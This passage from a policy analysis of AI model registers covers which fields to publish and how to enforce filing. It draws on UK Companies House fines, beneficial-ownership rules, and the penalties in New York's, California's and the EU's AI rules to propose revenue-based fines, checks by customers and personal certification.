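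Italy had already changed its access rules in a decree that took effect on 9 January 2026. Members of the public must now show a "direct, concrete and current" interest, need the information to defend a legal right, and have documents showing that the beneficial owner differs from the legal owner. This last condition is nearly circular, because an applicant who could prove who the beneficial owner was would have little need for the register. It also looks narrower than the EU directive, which presumes that journalists and campaigners in this field have a legitimate interest.

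A legislature that creates a model register could reduce this risk by putting the duty to file, access for officials and access for the public in separate sections, and by stating that each remains in force if a court strikes down another. This would only partly have helped Italy, because the trustee firms also contested their duty to register. But a privacy objection to public access would be much less likely to end officials' access.

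### What to publish about a model

New York's rules leave outsiders with an uneven view of its AI developers.

| Information | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|
| Names of large developers that have filed | Yes, on the state office's list |
| Contact details in the disclosure statement | No |
| Owners in the disclosure statement | Perhaps, through a freedom of information request |
| Safety framework | Yes, on the developer's website, with redactions |
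| Report at a model's release | Yes, on the developer's website, with redactions |
| Safety incident reports | No, exempt from freedom of information requests |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No, exempt |
| A list of each developer's models | The office does not collect one |

The developer decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must describe what it left out and why. The state can ask to see the full version, but readers cannot.

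McKernon and colleagues recommended that a model register start out confidential, apart from the public index of registered models. They worried that publishing the location of hardware or the names of people with access to a model could invite sabotage or theft. Criminals might use test results to find models that could help them. Details of a model's size and design would help competitors and might encourage developers to race one another.

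These are good reasons to withhold particular fields. McKernon and colleagues also argued that a closed register would be quicker to set up, partly because "private registries face less public scrutiny". Less scrutiny would help the officials who run the register, but it is an argument against confidentiality if they depend on outsiders to notice errors.

The European court's reasoning applies only partly to a model register. The court was protecting people from having their wealth exposed, and a model's training compute is not personal data. The names of contacts and private investors are personal data, so a European register would probably have to restrict access to those fields. A company's claim to a trade secret is a commercial interest, and it weakens with time. Competitors would gain little from knowing the training compute of a two-year-old model, but the address of a data centre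 may stay sensitive as long as the building is in use.

A register could therefore publish each released model's name, identifier, developer and parent model. Cursor's customers could have used such a register to see which model Composer 2 was built on. Anyone who found a clue that contradicted an entry, like the label in Composer 2's traffic, could send the registrar a discrepancy report.

The register could list training compute in bands, as the British register does with shareholdings, for example from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's best outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, so a competitor would learn little from a band this wide that it could not already estimate. But if an entry gave a band below 10^26 and researchers estimated 10^27, they would have good reason to alert the registrar.

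Unreleased models are harder to check from outside, because even disclosing that one exists can reveal a company's plans. The registrar could keep those entries confidential until release, but then outsiders could not notice a missing entry. Employees could catch some omissions if the law required each developer to tell its staff which models it had registered. An engineer who had worked on a model missing from the list would then know it was unregistered and could report it.

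## Penalties and conditions for doing business

An engineer's report about an unregistered model is useful only if the registrar can act on it. Governments have two main ways to make people file: punishing missing or false entries, and barring anyone without an entry from doing something they want to do, such as selling a building. Britain has used both on foreign companies that own land there, and its accounts show that the fines have brought in little money.

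### Fines on foreign landowners

New Law Journal's *40% missing from overseas property register* (2023) reported that 12,930 of 32,440 overseas companies with UK property had missed the 31 January 2023 deadline, which exposed each of them to fines of £2,500 a day, or about £32 million a day in total. But the regulations that let Companies House impose fines came into force only in June, and Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* dates the first fine to 28 July 2023. In practice the registrar charges a fixed £10,000, £20,000 or £50,000 for each property, depending on its value.

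By September 2023 most of the missing companies had filed anyway. Companies House's *The Register of Overseas Entities* (2023) put compliance at around 90 percent, with just over 29,000 companies registered. About 9,500 of them had registered since February. Fines had barely begun then, but unregistered owners already could not easily sell, lease or borrow against their land. The threat of a fine may also have led some companies to register, and the totals don't show how many registered for each reason.

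Most of the fines have gone unpaid. By spring 2025 companies had paid 14 of 444 fines, or £700,000 out of £22.99 million, according to Scottish Financial News' *UK collects just 3% of fines from offshore firms*. A year later the total had reached 445 fines, and Companies House had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them. In 2025–26 it wrote off 119 fines worth £6.6 million because the companies had since registered. These companies supplied the missing information up to three years late and paid nothing.

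For the remaining debts, the registrar can ask a court for a charge on the property, which gives the government a claim on the proceeds when the owner sells. According to the accounts, these charges are expected to recover most of the money, though it may take more than ten years. A foreign AI developer may own nothing in the country on which a court could place a charge. In the Department for Business and Trade's *Foreign Companies* (2025), a minister acknowledged that fines on overseas companies are hard to enforce, and pointed to the ban on dealing in land.

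Neither measure did much about false entries. In June 2026 the same minister told Parliament that Companies House had found no breaches of the beneficial ownership rules by overseas companies in 2025, and so had issued no penalties (Department for Business and Trade, *Foreign Companies*, 2026). Yet companies that claimed to have no beneficial owner made 19 percent of that year's purchases. Many of these claims may be true, but Companies House had not shown that any were false.

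### Fines on British companies

Domestic companies have rarely been prosecuted, and the fines have been small. Between March 2018 and March 2025, courts convicted 304 companies and 336 directors of offences under the ownership rules, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Companies* (2025). Fines totalled £336,828, averaging about £520 per company and £530 per director, although the most serious offences carry up to two years in prison. The register holds roughly five million companies, so on average courts convicted fewer than one in 100,000 a year. Company convictions fell from 68 in 2019–20 to 13 in 2024–25.

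Since 2024 Companies House has also been able to fine companies without going to court. Fines range from £250 for a first minor offence to £2,000 for a very serious repeated one. The registrar must first send a warning, and a company that corrects the breach within 28 days owes nothing, according to SE Solicitors' *Companies House*. The registrar must also be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the company committed an offence before imposing a fine. That is easy to show when a document is missing but hard when a false owner has convincing papers.

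Mondaq's *Companies House claims new powers are yielding real world impact* reports early results from a pilot targeting companies that had not filed their annual confirmation statement. The registrar sent 419 warnings and 192 penalty notices. Forty-eight companies then complied, 12 paid, 33 chose to dissolve, and another 78 were being removed from the register. The fines were more effective at getting companies to file than at punishing them, and a company with nothing to lose could close instead.

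Penalties for late accounts arise automatically from the filing date, so the registrar does not have to prove anything. They range from £150 to £1,500 for a private company. In 2025–26 Companies House levied 303,412 of them, worth £156 million, and collected £93 million in cash, some of it from earlier years. But nearly a quarter of the penalties were doubled because the company had also filed late the year before, so some firms seem to treat the fine as a running cost.

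The Insolvency Service's first prosecutions over identity checks also ended in small fines. On 16 September 2026 a London magistrates' court fined three directors £166, £307 and £80, plus costs and surcharges, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). English courts usually set such fines by income, so the sums partly reflect what the defendants could pay. One director had signed accounts and taken part in board decisions while unverified. He or she completed the check about nine months late, shortly before the hearing.

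Supervisors of gatekeepers have a similar problem. FATF reviewed how well countries punish banks, agents and other supervised firms that neglect their duties, which is separate from punishing false register entries. Sanctions had limited or no effect in 59 percent of the 59 country reports it examined. Better laws had not been enough, since 65 percent of assessed countries had adequate rules on sanctions, up from 23 percent in the previous round.

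The same data suggest that supervisors need a choice of penalties. Sanctions almost never worked where supervisors had few to choose from. They had at least some effect in about 70 percent of cases where supervisors had a wide range, which might include removing managers or withdrawing a licence. Only about thirteen countries had such a range, so the percentage is rough, and reviewers may not have judged range and effect independently.

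### What AI laws can impose

New York penalizes failures involving its disclosure statement separately from other breaches. Under New York General Business Law, after notice and a hearing, the state office can fine a large frontier developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file the statement or correct false information in it. For other breaches, such as failing to report a safety incident or follow its own safety framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The version of the act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 had set these limits at $10 million and $30 million.

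California's SB 53 also relies on the attorney general to seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. It has no register, so it has no penalty for a missing entry. In the EU, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose these fines for failing to notify it or for giving misleading answers to its questions.

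| | Missing or false register entry | Other breaches | Power to stop sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $1,000 a day | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The act forbids operating without a current statement but gives the office no express power to shut a model down |
| California | No register | Up to $1 million | No express power |
| European Union | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

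The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is no record yet of how large its fines will be.

### A year without filing in New York

At $1,000 a day, a developer that files nothing for a year owes New York $365,000. For a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.07 percent of annual revenue, or about six and a half hours' worth. For Newlab, the hypothetical subsidiary of a group with $30 billion in revenue, it is about six and a half minutes of the group's revenue.

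The sum is still far larger than the cost of filing. If a lawyer could prepare the statement for $20,000, a developer with nothing to hide would save money by filing. The penalty is a much weaker incentive for a developer that has a reason not to disclose. If that developer would lose a $50 million contract by naming an investor, it could pay the fine for more than a century before filing became cheaper.

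False entries may cost even less. The section sets a penalty for each day that a developer "fails to correct false information" but does not specify when the count begins. Suppose Newlab leaves an investor off its statement, the office notifies it 700 days after the filing, and Newlab corrects the entry ten days later. Newlab owes $710,000 if the count starts at the filing, but only $10,000 if it starts at the notice. Under the second reading, a developer that planned to lie would risk very little. The office could settle this in its rules by counting from the date of the false filing.

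The daily charge comes "in addition to any other penalty" under the act. The attorney general could argue that a missing or false statement is also a failure to transmit a compliant document, which would add a penalty of up to $1 million. The New York State Senate's text also leaves duties under other laws in place. Under general state law, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law, and this may be the state's best way to enforce the ban on operating without a statement. Knowingly filing a false document with a state office can be a crime, and a listed company that misled investors about the same facts could face securities claims. Customers and rivals cannot sue under the act itself.

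McKernon and colleagues preferred fines set as a share of turnover, because any fixed sum would be too heavy for a small academic team or too light for a large laboratory. Their precedents include the $2.3 billion Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, about 4.6 percent of its turnover, and Volkswagen's $4.3 billion penalty for cheating emissions tests, about 1.9 percent of its sales. Both offences were much more serious than a missed filing, though Volkswagen's deception of a regulator is close to a developer lying about a model. These cases justify large fines for deliberate falsehood more than for lateness.

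### Allowing only registered models

McKernon and colleagues would rely less on fines than on requiring business customers to check the index before using a model. They argued that a tax authority can audit only as many people as its staff can handle, whereas this rule spreads the work of checking across the market. Many American employers already use the government's E-Verify system to check workers' eligibility in a similar way.

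Suppose a hospital buys software that summarises medical records using a model from a developer called Alder. Before launching the product, the software firm looks up the model's identifier in the public index and saves a copy of the result. In their contract, Alder promises that the entry is accurate and current. The software shows the hospital a digital certificate, much like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site. If Alder has no entry, the software firm has to switch to another model or risk a fine. McKernon and colleagues would scale fines to the size of the customer and the seriousness of the breach, and in practice would not enforce the duty against ordinary members of the public. The duty would begin 6 to 12 months after the register opens.

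Checking would cost each customer $30 a year if it took half an hour at $60 an hour. For 50,000 businesses, the total would be $1.5 million, nearly twice the estimate of $850,000 for checking every developer's filings. The total would fall if the duty applied only to cloud platforms and software firms that resell access, since they could check once for all their customers. A business whose supplier lost its registration would face a larger cost, because it might have to replace a model its staff depended on. A rule that stopped new contracts immediately but gave existing customers 90 days to switch would reduce that cost.

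As with New York's list of developers, a missing entry is ambiguous. The model may fall below the compute threshold, or its developer may have failed to register it, and a customer cannot measure training compute to find out. The developer could sign a statement that the model is below the threshold, and would be liable to customers if the statement was false. Without such a rule, cautious businesses might refuse every unlisted model, including small ones that the law was never meant to cover.

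The proposal has no effect on a model without customers. Northlab, the Canadian developer that keeps its model for its own staff, would lose no sales by staying off the index. Similarly, Britain's ban on dealing has little effect on a foreign landowner who never plans to sell or borrow. For internal models, a registrar has to rely on fines, audits and the duty to list unreleased models alongside those on sale.

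A condition for doing business would only partly reach open-weight models. A person who downloads the weights and runs them at home will probably not consult an index, and the developer may not care whether that person does. But many businesses use open models through cloud companies that host them, and there are few enough of these companies for an official to check. The hosts could refuse to offer a base model with no entry in the index, or a modified version that does not name the model it was built from.

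The rule also would not bind foreign customers. A hospital in Toronto has no duty under New York law, so a developer with enough buyers elsewhere can give up its New York customers. The rule would be stronger if several large markets adopted it and used the same identifiers. A government can begin with its own purchases, which require no new power over private customers. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, and its agencies could require a supplier's model to come from a developer that is on that list or has declared that the law does not cover it.

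The index would show only that an entry exists. Foreign companies got past Britain's land rule by filing entries that named no owner, and a developer could likewise file a false compute figure and keep selling. For the rule to work against false entries, the registrar would need the power to suspend an entry it had shown to be false. Officials would probably hesitate to suspend a model that thousands of businesses use, so they would need milder measures first, such as the public notes that Companies House already adds to its register.

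### Personal liability

A fine too small to affect a company can still matter to the person who signs the form. British ownership law covers both companies and their officers, but in practice only directors have paid. Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy figures show no fines on other officers up to September 2022. The largest fine in the identity cases of September 2026 went to a director who had verified his own identity but knew that a fellow director had not. The court convicted him of failing to take reasonable steps to stop her from acting as a director.

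This duty gives honest directors a reason to question dishonest or careless ones. It is less useful when the director is a front. The Kent woman who fronted for Lemixton Solutions would have been easy to prosecute, but the person behind the company remained unknown. Frontier developers have publicly named executives who want to keep their careers, so personal liability should affect them more than the directors of shell companies.

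New York's and California's acts and the EU's rules for general-purpose models set fines for developers but not for their officers. New York's three contacts are responsible only for receiving inquiries. A register could borrow from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after accounting scandals. The act requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to personally certify their accounts, and a wilfully false certificate carries up to 20 years in prison. An AI developer's chief executive could certify that its list of models is complete, and the head of training could certify the compute figures.

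Holding signatories personally liable has drawbacks. Companies may have a junior employee sign, so the law has to specify who signs. An executive who cannot check every log may demand layers of internal paperwork or refuse to sign. Liability should therefore require knowledge or a failure to take reasonable steps, as in the British case. Disqualification may suit the offence better than prison, since FATF's examples of sanctions include barring people from working in their sector.

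### Second chances for late filers

Companies House now gives a company several chances to file without paying a fine. It sends a warning, allows 28 days, and has cancelled fines after late registration. This policy makes sense if the aim is to get information, and an amnesty can bring in people who missed a deadline and fear a penalty if they come forward. But if every late filer avoids a fine, companies have good reason to wait for the warning letter before filing.

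Faults in the registrar's own systems are another reason for leniency. In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked the government to suspend penalties while the online identity service was malfunctioning. In the Department for Business and Trade's *Companies House* (2025), the minister accepted that some users had met problems but noted that more than two million people had used the system successfully. A general suspension would have excused many people the faults had not affected, so a registrar does better to excuse only those who can show that they tried to file.

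A model register could open with a single amnesty of perhaps six months, during which developers could list older and unreleased models without penalty. After that, a late filer could pay a reduced fine, and a developer that corrected an error before the registrar noticed it could pay nothing. The amnesty should not cover deliberate falsehoods. New York is harsher on errors in the disclosure statement, because its act excuses reasonable, good-faith statements about catastrophic risk but has no such defence for that document. An honest mistake in a list of owners can therefore draw the same daily fine as a lie, unless the office allows for it at the hearing.

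### The case against heavy penalties

Heavy penalties can lead developers to leave a country. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion in revenue worldwide, including $300 million in a small country that can fine it 3 percent of the worldwide figure. The largest fine is $900 million, or three years of local sales. If the developer makes $60 million a year in profit there and thinks it has a one in ten chance of the full fine each year, its expected annual fine is $90 million, which exceeds its profit, so it should withdraw. But a one in ten chance is plausible only if the rules are vague or the developer intends to break them. A clear form, a warning and time to correct mistakes would bring the risk for an honest filer close to zero.

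A more serious danger is that penalties could discourage disclosure, because developers choose much of what they reveal. McKernon and colleagues would require developers to report the results of tests they had run, but would not require any particular test. If a mistaken report could bring an enormous fine, some developers would test less, fill the form with qualifications, or leave out every optional item. Lawyers might advise a company not to recheck an old compute figure if finding an error would create a liability. Waiving penalties for prompt corrections removes much of this incentive.

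Officials also hesitate to use penalties that seem out of proportion. Britain's daily fines could have reached £1 billion within weeks but produced almost nothing. The US Corporate Transparency Act threatened wilful violators with fines of $500 a day and up to two years in prison, which probably made it easier for small-business groups to campaign against it. The Treasury then stopped enforcing it against American companies. But Spotlight on Corruption notes that British fines reach only £2,000 even in the worst cases, and argues that nearly a million warning letters will be meaningless without strong enforcement.

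A modest daily fine based on the developer's revenue would address several of these objections. After a 28-day warning, a late filer could owe 0.01 percent of its annual revenue a day, up to 3 percent. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay nothing if it filed within the warning period, $500,000 if it filed ten days after the period ended, and $15 million if it still had not filed after a year.
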